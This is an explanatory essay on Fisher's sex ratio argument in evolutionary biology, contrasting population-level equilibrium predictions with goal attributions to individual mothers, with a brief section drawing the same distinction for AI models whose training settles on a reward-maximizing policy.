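# Equilibrium predictions and goal attributions: Fisher's sex ratio argument and trained AI models

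## Two readings of a prediction about evolved or trained behaviour

Fisher's sex ratio argument is the standard explanation in evolutionary biology for why most species with two sexes produce sons and daughters in about equal numbers. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published it in 1930. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces evolutionary game theory back to this argument. The field uses mathematics to study cases in which a trait's success depends on what the rest of the population does.

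Fisher's sex ratio argument has two common wordings, one about mothers who want grandchildren and the other about a balance that a whole population reaches. How they relate also matters for AI models, because a developer who can predict where training will settle may be tempted to say that the model wants that result.

### The puzzle of the surplus males

Most species have a sex ratio close to 1:1 at the start of life (Waples, 2024, *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*). This is puzzling in species where a few males father most of the young. Among southern elephant seals, dominant males guard groups of females on the breeding beach and drive other males away. *Offspring sex ratio increases with paternal reproductive success* (Allegue, Guinet and colleagues, 2024) reports on one such colony on the Kerguelen Archipelago. The researchers took skin samples from 74 breeding males in 2017 and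 from weaned pups the following year, then used genetic markers to identify the fathers of 540 of the 946 pups. About 20% of the sampled males had fathered 80% of those 540, and a single male had fathered 66. Yet 474 of the 946 pups were male and 472 were female.

A colony like this could get by with far fewer males. Most sons will leave few offspring or none, so it is puzzling that mothers do not bear mostly daughters. In 1710 John Arbuthnot, physician to the Queen of England, took the even ratio in humans as evidence that the Creator favours monogamy. Skyrms points out in *Evolution of the Social Contract* that this does not explain the even ratio in elephant seals and antelope. Charles Darwin gave the core of the modern answer in the first edition of *The Descent of Man*, but withdrew it in the second and left the problem for the future.

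The modern answer starts from the fact that every offspring has one mother and one father. The males of a generation therefore have exactly as many offspring, in total, as the females do. If females outnumber males, the average male must have more offspring than the average female. A parent with an inherited tendency to bear sons will then have more grandchildren than other parents, and the tendency will spread. As it spreads, males become more common and the advantage of bearing them shrinks, until it vanishes at equal numbers. When males are in excess, the same process runs the other way. (Equal numbers follow only if a son and a daughter cost their parents the same; Fisher's own conclusion concerns equal spending on the two sexes.)

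The argument holds even if most males fail to breed. Skyrms compares a son to a lottery ticket. If only half the males breed, those that do have twice as many offspring, so the expected number of offspring per son is unchanged. This is an average over all sons, and the odds may differ for particular parents. Allegue and colleagues estimated that the chance of a pup being male rose from 43% for the least successful fathers to 54% for the most successful. The effect was weak, but an even split across a colony can hide differences between families.

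There are two ways to read this answer:

- Each mother tries to have as many grandchildren as she can, and so tends to bear whichever sex is scarcer.
- Selection changes the mix of inherited tendencies in the population until neither sex pays better than the other.

The statement about mothers is a *goal attribution*, a claim that a particular organism or AI model pursues a goal, whether the speaker means it literally or as a useful fiction. The statement about the population is an *equilibrium prediction*, a claim about the state at which selection or training stops producing change.

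Fisher's wording fits the population reading. In *Sexual Reproduction and Sexual Selection*, the chapter of his 1930 book that contains the argument, he writes of parents whose "innate tendencies" cause them to produce an excess of males, and who therefore become the ancestors of a larger share of later generations. He comes closest to describing a motive when he remarks that instinct leads parents to spend food and effort on their young, but he does not suggest that any parent aims for a sex ratio or for grandchildren. Skyrms's lottery ticket slightly suggests the other reading, since people buy tickets hoping to win, but Skyrms uses it only to explain an average.

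### Selection, best responses and stable strategies

Both readings rely on a few ideas from evolutionary theory. An organism's *fitness* is its expected reproductive success. Biologists often measure it by counting offspring, but here we need to count grandchildren, because a mother of ten sons and a mother of ten daughters have the same number of children but can have different numbers of grandchildren.

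Selection also requires *heritable variation*, meaning that individuals differ in some trait and offspring tend to resemble their parents in it. If every mother had the same inherited tendency, no tendency could replace another, even if a mutant with a different one would have done better.

Given both ingredients, a simple model tracks the change from one generation to the next. A strategy here is just an inherited way of behaving. If a share p of the population follows it, its fitness is W and the average fitness of the population is W̄, then its share in the next generation is

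p′ = p × W / W̄

If 10% of a population follows a strategy whose fitness is 20% above average, 12% will follow it one generation later. If its fitness stayed 20% above that of its rivals, the strategy would eventually take over. The sex ratio, however, is subject to *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a strategy's fitness changes as it and its rivals become more or less common. In *Models of sex ratio evolution*, Seger and Stubblefield describe the underlying principle as a tendency for members of the minority sex to have higher fitness than members of the majority sex. An *equilibrium* in this model is a state in which every strategy present has the same fitness, so the shares stop changing.

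Road traffic gives an everyday example of a balance that nobody aims at. Suppose 1,500 people drive to work each morning and can take either of two roads. The back road always takes 30 minutes. The main road takes 20 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. Some drivers switch to the main road when it has fewer than 1,000 cars, because it is then faster, and some switch back when it has more. Traffic settles with 1,000 cars on the main road and 500 on the back road, and both journeys take 30 minutes. Transport researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium. An overview co-written by Stier-Moses describes it as a steady state that drivers reach by repeatedly adjusting their routes until none can shorten their journey by switching alone.

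No driver in this example wants a split of 1,000 to 500, and few would know the numbers. The drivers do want a short journey, but the evidence for that comes from what we already know about drivers, not from the car counts. With the seals, the dispute is about whether individuals have any relevant goal.

Game theory supplies the vocabulary for balances of this kind. A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any available alternative, given what everyone else does. When every participant is playing a best response to the others, the result is a Nash equilibrium. The words "at least as well" leave room for ties, and ties cause trouble in evolution: a mutant that does exactly as well as everyone else meets no resistance and may drift upwards in number. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price therefore introduced a stricter idea in 1973. An *evolutionarily stable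 strategy*, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once the whole population follows it. For contests between pairs, write π(A | B) for the payoff to strategy A when it meets strategy B. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative M, one of these holds:

- π(S | S) > π(M | S), so that the alternative does worse against the established strategy; or
- π(S | S) = π(M | S) and π(S | M) > π(M | M), so that the two tie against the established strategy, but the established strategy does better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself.

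The best-known illustration is the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a Dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. Suppose the resource adds 2 units of fitness and an injury removes 4. Two Hawks then average −1 each, a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2 and the Dove gets 0, and two Doves get 1 each by sharing. Now suppose that every animal plays Hawk half the time and Dove half the time. This is a *mixed strategy*, in which one individual takes different actions with fixed probabilities. Against such a population, Hawk and Dove both average 0.5, so every possible strategy is a best response.

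The half-and-half strategy is nonetheless an ESS, because it passes the tie-breaking test. It averages −0.5 against Hawks, who get −1 against each other, and 1.5 against Doves, who get 1 against each other. It also does better against any other mixture of the two than that mixture does against itself. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no ESS, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows.

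The best sex ratio for a mother depends on what the other mothers are producing, much as the best move in a contest depends on what the opponent does. The difference is that she has no single opponent, since her sons and daughters will find mates in the population at large. The terms "strategy", "payoff" and "best response" can easily mislead here because they come from the study of people who deliberate. In the evolutionary version, a strategy is an inherited tendency and a payoff is a change in fitness, and the mathematics holds whether or not anything in the population makes a choice.

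### Three things a goal attribution can mean

The statement "the mother tries to have grandchildren" is also ambiguous. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes three settings in which biologists speak of goals and make different claims.

In the mid-twentieth century, biologists and philosophers tried to say what is special about processes such as a salmon's return to its native stream or the regulation of water in human blood. The philosopher Ernest Nagel pointed to two features. Such a process can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes, and it corrects itself when something pushes it off course. For example, when the water content of blood is disturbed, it returns to about 90%.

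This is a claim about patterns of behaviour, and Okasha doubts that such patterns are enough to establish a goal. A marble released in a bowl ends up at the bottom from many starting points, but hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. Conversely, a salmon may still have the goal of reaching its native stream after the stream has dried up. Behaviour alone also often fits several possible goals. The sex ratio adds a further complication, because a population that drifts away from equal numbers of males and females tends to return to them. If recovering from disturbance were enough for having a goal, the population might have a stronger claim to one than any individual mother.

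**Acting from an inner representation of the end.** Researchers who study animal minds usually call behaviour goal-directed only when it results from an internal state that represents the outcome, together with something like a desire for it. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test with rats that press a lever for food. The experimenter uses conditioning to make the food unattractive to the rat. If the rat was pressing for the sake of the food, it should then press less, but if it keeps pressing as before, its behaviour is habit.

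Such tests are needed because behaviour that looks clever can have simple causes. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they appear to plan the route in advance. Experiments showed that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision. In this sense, a seal would have the goal of having grandchildren only if something inside her represented that outcome, consciously or not, and influenced the sex of her pups.

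**Describing what a trait evolved to do.** Evolutionary biologists often speak as if an organism wanted whatever its traits evolved to achieve. For example, worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may explain this by saying that the bee wants the queen's offspring to be reared instead. "Wants" is shorthand for the reason the behaviour evolved, and the biologist need not believe that the bee has such a desire. Okasha thinks the bee's nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid for it to have one. He defends the shorthand as more than idle metaphor, provided that the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all serve one overall goal.

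These claims can involve different goals even for a single behaviour. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued from experiments with artificial light that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant. But constant light is probably not why the behaviour evolved. Okasha suggests that it evolved because of something that varies with light, such as the risk from predators. The plankton then correct for changes in light, but the as-if description would be that they want to avoid being eaten. Neither statement requires a plankton to represent anything.

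### The same question about a trained model

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. The weights encode a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action or answer in each situation. Developers produce this rule through training instead of writing it by hand. In the type of training closest to natural selection, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make answers with higher rewards more probable. This cycle repeats many times. If further training no longer makes any systematic change to the policy, the model is at a *training equilibrium*.

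Training resembles evolution only loosely. Selection changes a population by replacing some individuals with the descendants of others, whereas training usually alters one set of weights repeatedly. A model's reward also may not depend on what other models do, though it can when developers train several models together.

Even so, the same two readings are possible here. Suppose that a developer rewards a model whenever users rate its answers highly, and that training settles on a policy that earns high ratings. One person says that the model is trying to please its users. Another says only that training changed the weights until no further adjustment raised the reward. The first statement is ambiguous in the same way as the one about the mother seal. It might mean that the model finds ways to earn a high rating even when a user or a task makes that difficult, or that something inside the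 model represents the rating and guides its answers. It might also be shorthand for what the developer's reward favoured. The question is whether knowing where training settles is enough to establish any of these about a particular model.

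## How Fisher's argument leads to equal investment in sons and daughters

Fisher's equilibrium follows from a simple count that doesn't depend on what a mother wants. If a generation of 400 sons and 600 daughters goes on to have 1,200 children, each of those children has one father among the 400 and one mother among the 600. The average son therefore has 1,200 / 400 = 3 children, and the average daughter has 1,200 / 600 = 2.

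If mothers in this generation each have ten children but differ in their inherited tendency to bear sons, those with more sons can expect more grandchildren. A mother of ten sons can expect 30 grandchildren, and a mother of ten daughters can expect 20. A mother whose family matches the population, with four sons and six daughters, can expect 24, 12 through her sons and 12 through her daughters.

To put this generally, let r be the share of sons among one mother's children and s the share of sons in the whole population. If the generation contains K children, who go on to have N children in total, the average son has N/(sK) of them and the average daughter has N/((1 − s)K). A mother of n children has rn sons and (1 − r)n daughters, so her expected number of grandchildren is

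(nN/K) × [r/s + (1 − r)/(1 − s)]

The factor nN/K is the same for all mothers with n children. What distinguishes them is the part in square brackets, which we can call w. In the example nN/K is 12, and the results are:

| Ten children | r | w when s = 0.4 | Expected grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sons | 1 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Five sons, five daughters | 0.5 | 2.08 | 25 |
| Four sons, six daughters | 0.4 | 2.0 | 24 |
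| All daughters | 0 | 1.67 | 20 |

A mother who matches the population always scores 2, because every grandchild has two grandmothers and so enters the count twice.

As an inherited tendency to bear sons spreads, its advantage shrinks. A mother who bears only sons has 25% more grandchildren than average when 40% of the population's children are male, 11% more at 45% and only 2% more at 49%. The slope of w shows where this stops:

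dw/dr = 1/s − 1/(1 − s) = (1 − 2s) / (s(1 − s))

The slope is positive when s is below one half, so extra sons increase w, and negative when s is above one half, so extra daughters increase w. When s is exactly one half, the slope is zero and w is 2 for every value of r.

The slope of w does not depend on r, so w is a straight line in r, and a mother's best response is all sons or all daughters whenever the population has unequal numbers of the two. In the population with 40% sons, a mother who maximized her grandchildren would bear only sons. Having five sons and five daughters, which people often think the theory recommends, would give her 25 grandchildren instead of 30. If every mother made the extreme choice at once, the next generation would have no daughters. So selection on the population stops at the 1:1 ratio, but a mother who maximized her grandchildren would not generally produce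 that ratio in her own family.

### From equal numbers to equal spending

The argument so far assumes that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. Seger and Stubblefield consider a species in which a daughter takes twice the resources of a son, so a mother who could raise twelve sons could instead raise six daughters. Suppose the typical mother raises four of each. Sons and daughters are then equally common and have equally many children on average, but a mother who raises only sons has twelve children instead of eight, and so 50% more grandchildren. Sons become more common until the typical family has six sons and three daughters. A son then has half as many children as a daughter on average but takes half the resources to raise.

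The general result takes only a few lines. Let a son cost C and a daughter D, and give each of n mothers a budget T. One mother spends a share x of her budget on sons, while the population as a whole spends a share y. She raises xT/C sons out of a total of nyT/C, so her sons make up x/(ny) of all sons. The budget and the cost have both cancelled. The same happens with daughters, and her expected number of grandchildren is

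(N/n) × [x/y + (1 − x)/(1 − y)]

This is the earlier expression with shares of investment in place of shares of children. The slope is therefore zero when y is one half, that is, when the population invests equally in sons and daughters. If there are M sons and F daughters, then M × C = F × D, so the sex that needs less investment per child is more numerous.

Fisher applied this to human births. Boys were more likely than girls to die in childhood, so parents invested less in the average boy born than in the average girl, but more per surviving boy once their investment in the boys who died is included. Suppose, for illustration, that raising a child takes 10 units of investment, that all girls survive, and that one boy in five dies after his parents have invested 5 units in him. The average investment per boy born is then 9 units. Parents invest equally in the two sexes when 100 boys are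 born for every 90 girls, and 80 boys and 90 girls reach independence. Fisher predicted more boys than girls at birth and fewer by the end of parental care, and thought that human births fitted this pattern fairly well.

Deaths after parental care ends have no such effect. Like males that fail to breed, they leave the average over all sons unchanged.

However, the evolutionary biologist Gardner (2023) points out in *The rarer-sex effect* that equal value leads to equal investment only if a little more investment in sons gives the same share of males' total success as the same increase for daughters gives of females' total success. Suppose a son's success rises with the power a of what his mother invests in sons, and a daughter's with the power b of what she invests in daughters. The equilibrium share of investment in sons is then a/(a + b). This share is one half if both returns are proportional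 to investment or diminish at the same rate. But if sons' success grows only with the square root of investment (a = ½) while daughters' success grows in proportion to it (b = 1), parents will invest a third of their resources in sons. Gardner expects such differences mainly in birds and mammals, which raise few young and care for them for a long time. Fisher's rule is more reliable for insects that lay many eggs and leave them.

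### Who counted grandchildren, and who spoke of strategies

The argument took almost a century to reach this form. In 1871 Darwin imagined a species with too many males and called the extra ones "superfluous". He reasoned that parents who had fewer sons and more daughters would be "more productive", and that their offspring would inherit the tendency. This is close to the modern argument, but Darwin did not specify that productivity should be measured in grandchildren. In *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that Darwin's reasoning also depends on monogamy, because a surplus male has to go without a mate only if animals pair off one to one.

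Nobody knows why Darwin withdrew the argument in 1874. Sober suggests it may have been because Darwin knew that gorillas, chimpanzees and many human societies were polygamous, which fit poorly with an explanation based on monogamy. The economist Osborne (1996), in *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio*, searched the published letters and summaries of the unpublished ones but found no conclusive explanation. He thinks that Darwin, who resented the interruption of preparing a new edition, may have misread his own argument in haste. Fisher later quoted the withdrawal but attributed it to the first edition, apparently unaware of what that edition had contained.

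Karl Düsing, a doctoral student at Jena, was the first to analyze the sex ratio by counting grandchildren, in work published in 1883 and 1884. He started from the fact that all males together have as many offspring as all females together. He calculated that if a population has twice as many males as females, a mother who has three daughters for every son will have 7/5 as many grandchildren as a mother who has three sons for every daughter. The calculation uses averages, so it does not require monogamy.

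Düsing, however, had a different process in mind from Fisher's. He thought animals had evolved to adjust the sex of their young when one sex became scarce among adults. This would be a conditional strategy, an inherited rule by which an individual changes its behaviour with its circumstances. Gardner notes that if every parent did this, the sex ratio might swing back and forth from one generation to the next instead of settling gradually. The same arithmetic fits both a population of parents who respond to scarcity and one whose inherited tendencies change slowly.

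In 1914, John Austin Cobb added parental resources to the argument. He argued that boys who die young leave more food for their brothers and sisters, so births should shift towards boys until this saving balances a boy's poorer chance of finding a mate. He also saw that counting grandchildren can mislead. In a growing population where men marry younger women, each man has more potential wives, because the women were born later, when there were more births. A mother of sons will then have more grandchildren than a mother of daughters, but they arrive later, when the population is larger, so each is a smaller fraction of its generation, and the two effects cancel exactly. The right measure is therefore a child's expected contribution to the ancestry of distant generations, which Fisher named *reproductive value*.

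Fisher almost certainly knew Cobb's paper, since the issue of *The Eugenics Review* that published it also carried two book reviews by Fisher. His 1930 version counts reproductive value instead of grandchildren. Each sex supplies half the ancestry of all future generations, so all the sons of a generation have the same total reproductive value as all the daughters. If parents invest less in sons than in daughters overall, each unit invested in sons yields more reproductive value. Fisher's new claim was that selection makes total investment in sons and daughters equal.

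The grammar of the passage also supports the population reading. The subject of the central sentence is the ratio: "the sex ratio will so adjust itself, under the influence of Natural Selection". The subject of the concluding sentence is selection, which "would thus raise the sex-ratio" until spending is equal. Parents are the subject of verbs such as "produce", but never of a verb that describes a choice. "Adjust itself" describes a statistic of the population, although it sounds purposeful.

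In 1953 R. F. Shaw and J. D. Mohler turned the argument into the formula that most later work has used. For a parent with m sons and f daughters, in a population with M sons and F daughters, the share of the grandchildren's genes that comes from that parent is

¼ × (m/M + f/F)

The formula has one factor of a half because the sons of a generation jointly supply half of the next generation's genes, as do the daughters, and another because a parent supplies half of each child's genes. Apart from a constant, the formula is the w derived above. Gardner gives Shaw and Mohler little credit, because Düsing had counted grandchildren seventy years earlier and Cobb had already improved on that measure. Seger and Stubblefield, who also recognize Düsing's priority, treat the formula as the basis of most later models. Both assessments are fair, since Düsing's work had been forgotten and later biologists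 took the mathematics from Shaw and Mohler.

According to Gardner, Jared Verner first applied the word "strategy" to sex ratios in 1965. Two years later the biologist William Hamilton (1967) explicitly compared the situation to game theory, calling it "a play by the individual against the population". He remarked that an imaginary individual "supposedly able to choose" the sex of its offspring would do best to produce only the rarer one. When Hamilton later worked out how insects should divide their eggs between the sexes, he said one could find the answer by supposing that each individual considers the other's intelligent policy, but he thought it more realistic to suppose that natural selection gradually shapes the behaviour of the species.

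Hamilton also called his solutions "unbeatable" rather than optimal, because such a ratio is the best reply to itself but may not be the best reply to any other ratio. In the table above, for example, when the population has 40% sons, an even split does better than the population's own ratio but worse than all sons. Hamilton's idea of an unbeatable ratio was one of the sources of Maynard Smith and Price's concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy.

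### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that sons compete for mates across the whole population. This is what allowed us to credit every son with the average success of all sons. It fails in many small insects and mites whose young mate where they hatch, before the females fly off. Suppose that n females lay their eggs in the same place and that their offspring mate only with each other. A mother's extra sons then compete largely with their own brothers, and fewer daughters are left for them to mate with. Hamilton calculated that the unbeatable share of sons is about

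(n − 1) / 2n

The predicted proportion of sons is a quarter with two females and approaches Fisher's one half as the number of females, n, grows. With a single female it is zero, which in practice means that she produces just enough sons to fertilize their sisters.

Bark beetles give a useful comparison because related species differ in where they mate. *Poecilips gedeanus* mates before leaving the place where it grew up, and a survey of 18 broods found 21 males among 196 beetles. *Carposinus perakensis* adults bore their way out and probably mate in a new gallery, and 26 of 58 young adults were male. In a third group, males fly to a new tree and attract up to eight females each, yet in almost all known cases these species also produce the sexes in equal numbers. As the theory predicts, the ratio depends heavily on whether siblings mate with each other and little, if at all, on whether one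 male has several mates, although the counts for single species are small.

The population must also be large. Otherwise one mother's children noticeably change the ratio that all the others face, and the ratio fluctuates by chance from one generation to the next. M and F in the formula then depend on m and f.

The argument also requires heritable variation that covers a wide enough range. If every inherited tendency in a population produced between 10% and 40% sons, selection could raise the share to 40% but no further until a new mutation appeared. If the range includes one half, the population can reach it even when the genetics are awkward. Hamilton simulated a population in which a single gene produced three genetic types of mother, who had only sons, equal numbers of sons and daughters, or only daughters. He disturbed the population by removing some types of mother, and in one run nearly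 all those left had only daughters. The overall share of sons returned to one half each time.

Finally, the derivation assumes that genes acting in a parent control the ratio, and that the parent passes those genes on equally through sons and daughters. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini reasoned in 1908 that if only mothers and daughters transmitted the relevant factor, selection would favour mothers who had only daughters. Hamilton gave the example of a mutation on the Y chromosome, which in many animals passes only from father to son. If the mutation makes sperm carrying the Y always reach the egg first, a male with it has only sons, all of whom carry it and compete for mates as well as any other male. The mutation therefore spreads however scarce females become. Hamilton started with one such male in a thousand and allowed each female two offspring, and the expected number of females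 fell below one by the fifteenth generation.

### Why equal investment is not best for the population

That extinction shows that selection within a population need not benefit the population as a whole, and the ordinary 1:1 ratio is a milder example. In many species the number of females limits how many young a population can produce, because one male can fertilize several females. Suppose each daughter will have two offspring if she finds a mate, and a male can fertilize ten females. A generation of 500 sons and 500 daughters then has 1,000 offspring, whereas one of 100 sons and 900 daughters has 1,800. If the population had the goal of growing, it should keep its ratio near one son to nine daughters. But in such a population w for a mother who bears only sons is 1/0.1 = 10, five times the average, so any heritable tendency to bear more sons would spread rapidly and growth would slow.

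Sober describes a case in which the two interests conflict within a single nest. Two female wasps lay ten eggs each in the same host, and their offspring mate only with each other. An "Even" mother has five sons and five daughters, while a "Biased" mother has one son and nine daughters. Each daughter then has ten offspring. The nest does best when both mothers are Biased, with 180 grandchildren, compared with 140 in a mixed nest and 100 when both mothers are Even.

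In the mixed nest, however, the Even mother does better than her neighbour. She gets 50 grandchildren through her five daughters, and her five sons, who are five of the six males in the nest, father about 117 of the 140, for a total of about 167. The Biased mother gets 90 through her daughters and about 23 through her one son, for a total of about 113. Wasps that live this way compete between nests as well as within them, and the result is a compromise. Hamilton noted that his unbeatable ratio of one quarter is halfway between the ratio that would be best for the pair and Fisher's one half, and that the pair's combined payoff at one quarter is also halfway between their payoffs at those two ratios. A single large population that mates at random has no separate nests to compete, so only the comparison between mothers matters.

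The biologist George Williams saw in 1966 that this difference could serve as a test. He argued that if selection had shaped sex ratios for the good of groups, populations with room to grow should have an excess of females. He reported that well-studied animals had ratios near 1:1 and took this as evidence against such selection. Sober objects that the report was wrong even as a summary of what biologists then knew, since many insects have a strong excess of females. Williams's point still holds for species that mate widely, such as the bark beetles with up to eight females to a male. These beetles could multiply faster with fewer males, but half their young are male.

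According to Seger and Stubblefield, Robert MacArthur showed in 1965 that, in many models where generations do not overlap, a population at Fisher's equilibrium does maximize one quantity, the number of males multiplied by the number of females. A large product does not benefit a seal or its colony. With 1,000 children who take equal resources to raise, 500 × 500 gives 250,000, compared with 240,000 for 400 × 600. If a daughter takes twice the resources of a son, the family of six sons and three daughters has a product of 18, compared with 16 for four of each. The product peaks when investment is equal because moving resources from one sex to the other then raises one number by the same percentage as it lowers the other.

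## What the population equilibrium leaves open about each mother

Selection on the sex ratio stops once a population has equal numbers of sons and daughters, but mothers can still differ greatly in their own shares of sons. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a mother whose share of sons is r has the score w = r/s + (1 − r)/(1 − s), where s is the population's share of sons. When s is one half, w is 2 for every value of r. A mother of ten sons can then expect as many grandchildren as a mother of ten daughters or a mother of five of each. Shyu and Caswell (2016), in *A demographic model for sex ratio evolution*, draw the usual conclusion that the equal ratio is an evolutionarily stable strategy, since no mutant can have higher fitness than the rest of the population. No mutant has lower fitness either, so selection does not favour any of the variants, which biologists call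 *selective neutrality*.

At the equilibrium, a mother who wanted as many grandchildren as possible would have no reason to prefer sons, daughters or an even split. Neither would a mother with the same number of children who wanted as few grandchildren as possible. Nobody could tell the two apart by looking at their families, which is awkward for anyone who reads Fisher's argument as a description of mothers who want grandchildren. The two would behave differently only if the population moved away from equal numbers of males and females and they could respond to the change.

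### Three populations with the same sex ratio

Imagine three large populations in which an inherited tendency sets a mother's chance of having a son at each birth. In all three, half of the children are male.

| Population | Chance that a birth is a son | Families whose first three children are of one sex |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% for every mother | 25% |
| Split | 100% for half the mothers, 0% for the other half | 100% |
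| Varied | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, each for a fifth of the mothers | 49% |

Every mother in the uniform population follows a mixed strategy, in which the two actions are having a son and having a daughter. The split population is a *polymorphism*, a lasting mix of individuals with different inherited strategies in one population. The varied population is also a polymorphism, although each of its mothers can have children of both sexes. All three populations satisfy Fisher's equilibrium condition, and every mother in them has a w of 2.

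Counting one mother's sons and daughters won't reveal which population she belongs to. Even in the uniform population, only about a quarter of mothers with ten children have exactly five sons and five daughters, just as ten coin tosses often give six or seven heads. Finding out whether mothers differ in their tendencies requires data from many families.

The split population can persist even though mothers who bear only sons leave no daughters to inherit the tendency, because their sons carry it. Suppose each child inherits the tendency of its mother or its father with equal chance, and that the tendency has an effect only in females. The population then settles into a state in which every male carries the all-sons tendency. Each son inherits it because both his parents have it. Each daughter has a mother with the all-daughters tendency and a father with the all-sons tendency, so half the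 daughters inherit each, and the next generation of mothers is split evenly again.

*The Dynamics of Sex Ratio Evolution* (Argasinski, 2013) analyses a more general model in which males carry sex-ratio genes without expressing them. In this model, a gene spreads faster when more of its current carriers belong to the scarcer sex. When half the population is male, neither sex is scarcer, so the gene frequencies stop changing, whatever sex ratios the genes produce.

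### Why the ratio is stable while the mix can drift

A population can therefore return to equal numbers after a disturbance without returning to its earlier mix of mothers. In a group of 100 mothers, suppose 20 bear only sons, 20 bear only daughters and 60 bear equal numbers of each. If two all-sons mothers happen to be replaced by balanced ones, the share of sons falls to 49%. All-sons mothers then score 2.04, all-daughters mothers 1.96 and balanced mothers almost exactly 2.

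If the shares then change in proportion to fitness, the population returns to 50% sons, with about 19 all-sons mothers, 19 all-daughters mothers and 62 balanced ones. Selection has corrected the imbalance between the two extreme types, partly by reducing the number of all-daughters mothers, but it has not returned the number of balanced mothers to 60. The next accident may raise or lower it again. Geneticists call such chance changes *genetic drift*. Over many generations, drift can move a population from one mixture in the table to another while its sex ratio barely changes.

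This can happen to a population at an ESS because the usual ESS test compares the established strategy with one alternative at a time, so it does not cover pairs of alternatives whose effects cancel. If all-sons mothers become common in a uniform population, s rises above one half and they do worse than the balanced mothers. All-daughters mothers also do worse if they become common. But if the two types increase together, s stays at one half and neither does worse.

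The Hawk-Dove game leaves the same question open. If half the animals always play Hawk and half always play Dove, each animal meets the same opponents, on average, as in a population where every animal plays each strategy half the time, and the payoffs are equal in both cases. In *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, Orzack and Hines (2005) call such models "degenerate" because they predict only the mixture in the population as a whole. They include the sex-ratio game when the population mates at random. Finding equal numbers of sons and daughters in such a population therefore confirms the equilibrium prediction without showing whether the mothers share a strategy.

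In *On the Evolution of Behavioral Heterogeneity in Individuals and Populations* (1998), the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compared populations of different individuals who each behave in one simple way with populations of similar individuals who each vary their behaviour. Their models ranged from selection in a changing environment to a Hawk-Dove game in a finite population. They found that selection can affect the two arrangements differently in subtle ways, although theorists often treat them as equivalent. Which one evolves therefore depends on details that the simplest models leave out.

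### Models that do predict what each individual will do

Fisher's equilibrium leaves each mother free to have any mix of sons and daughters because w is a straight line in r, and the line is flat when males and females are equally numerous. When a mother's own children compete with each other for mates, the line becomes a curve with a peak. In Hamilton's case of two females who lay their eggs in the same place, the unbeatable share of sons is one quarter. If each female lays eight eggs that become two sons and six daughters, and each daughter later has ten offspring, each mother gets 120 grandchildren.

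A mother who departs from one quarter sons has fewer grandchildren if her neighbour keeps to that ratio. With one son she gets about 113 grandchildren, and with three sons 116. With eight sons she gets only 48, because she has no daughters and her sons must compete to mate with the neighbour's six. In this case, therefore, the one-quarter ratio is a prediction about each mother.

An average sex ratio that matches the prediction doesn't show that the population is at equilibrium. Suppose one of the two mothers has four sons and four daughters while the other has eight daughters. A quarter of their young are sons, as Hamilton predicted, but the first mother gets 160 grandchildren and the second gets 80. If the difference in their sex ratios is inherited, selection will change the population.

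The biologist Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that a test of whether selection alone explains a trait should look at individuals as well as averages. On their view, lasting differences between individuals count against a model that predicts one best strategy, even if the average fits. This test is reasonable for Hamilton's model but not for Fisher's, because Fisher's equilibrium is compatible with both a wide spread of family ratios and no spread at all.

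A spread also need not be neutral. In some ant species, certain queens lay mostly male eggs and others mostly female eggs, which looks like the split population in the table. Helms, Reuter and Keller (2005) simulated one way such splits could evolve in *Sex-Ratio Conflict Between Queens and Workers in Eusocial Hymenoptera*. Ant workers are more closely related to their sisters than to their brothers (0.75 against 0.25 in the model), so selection favours workers who shift the colony towards females. A queen is equally related to her sons and daughters, so selection favours queens who resist that shift.

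In the simulations, interfering with the sex ratio reduced the colony's output, but strong interference brought more benefit per unit of output lost than moderate interference did. Moderate strategies lost both to strong interference and to no interference, which avoided the loss entirely. As a result, either the queens or the workers often divided into two types, one that biased the ratio strongly and one that left it alone. Fitness plotted against the amount of interference dips in the middle, whereas the curve is flat in Fisher's model and peaks in Hamilton's. Selection therefore keeps the two types apart, while in Fisher's model it has no effect on the mix. An observer who sees only that some colonies produce mostly males and others mostly females cannot tell these explanations apart.

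### How a small population favours balanced families

Fisher's line is perfectly flat only in an infinitely large population. In a real one, a mother who bears only sons raises the share of males slightly, which lowers the value of her own sons. Suppose nine mothers each have half sons and a tenth has only sons. The share of sons is then 55%, and

- the all-sons mother scores 1/0.55 = 1.82;
- each balanced mother scores 0.5/0.55 + 0.5/0.45 = 2.02.

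In a population of ten mothers, one who has only sons does 10% worse than the others, who each have equal numbers of sons and daughters. With 100 mothers, sons make up 50.5% of the offspring, and she does 1% worse, scoring 1.980 to the others' 2.000. Jared Verner noted the advantage of balanced families in small populations in 1965, and Taylor and Sauer examined it in more detail in 1980.

More generally, if one mother has a share r of sons and the other n − 1 mothers have half sons each, her score falls short of theirs by the fraction

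(2r − 1)² / n

When every other mother has half sons, an even split is now the single best response, so Fisher's argument does make a prediction about the individual, but a weak one. The penalty for deviating is proportional to the square of the mother's departure from one half and inversely proportional to the size of the population. A mother with 60% sons does 0.4% worse than the others in a population of ten, and 0.04% worse in a population of 100. If 945 seals each had half sons, one more seal with only sons would do about 0.1% worse than the others, and one with 60% sons would do about 0.004% worse.

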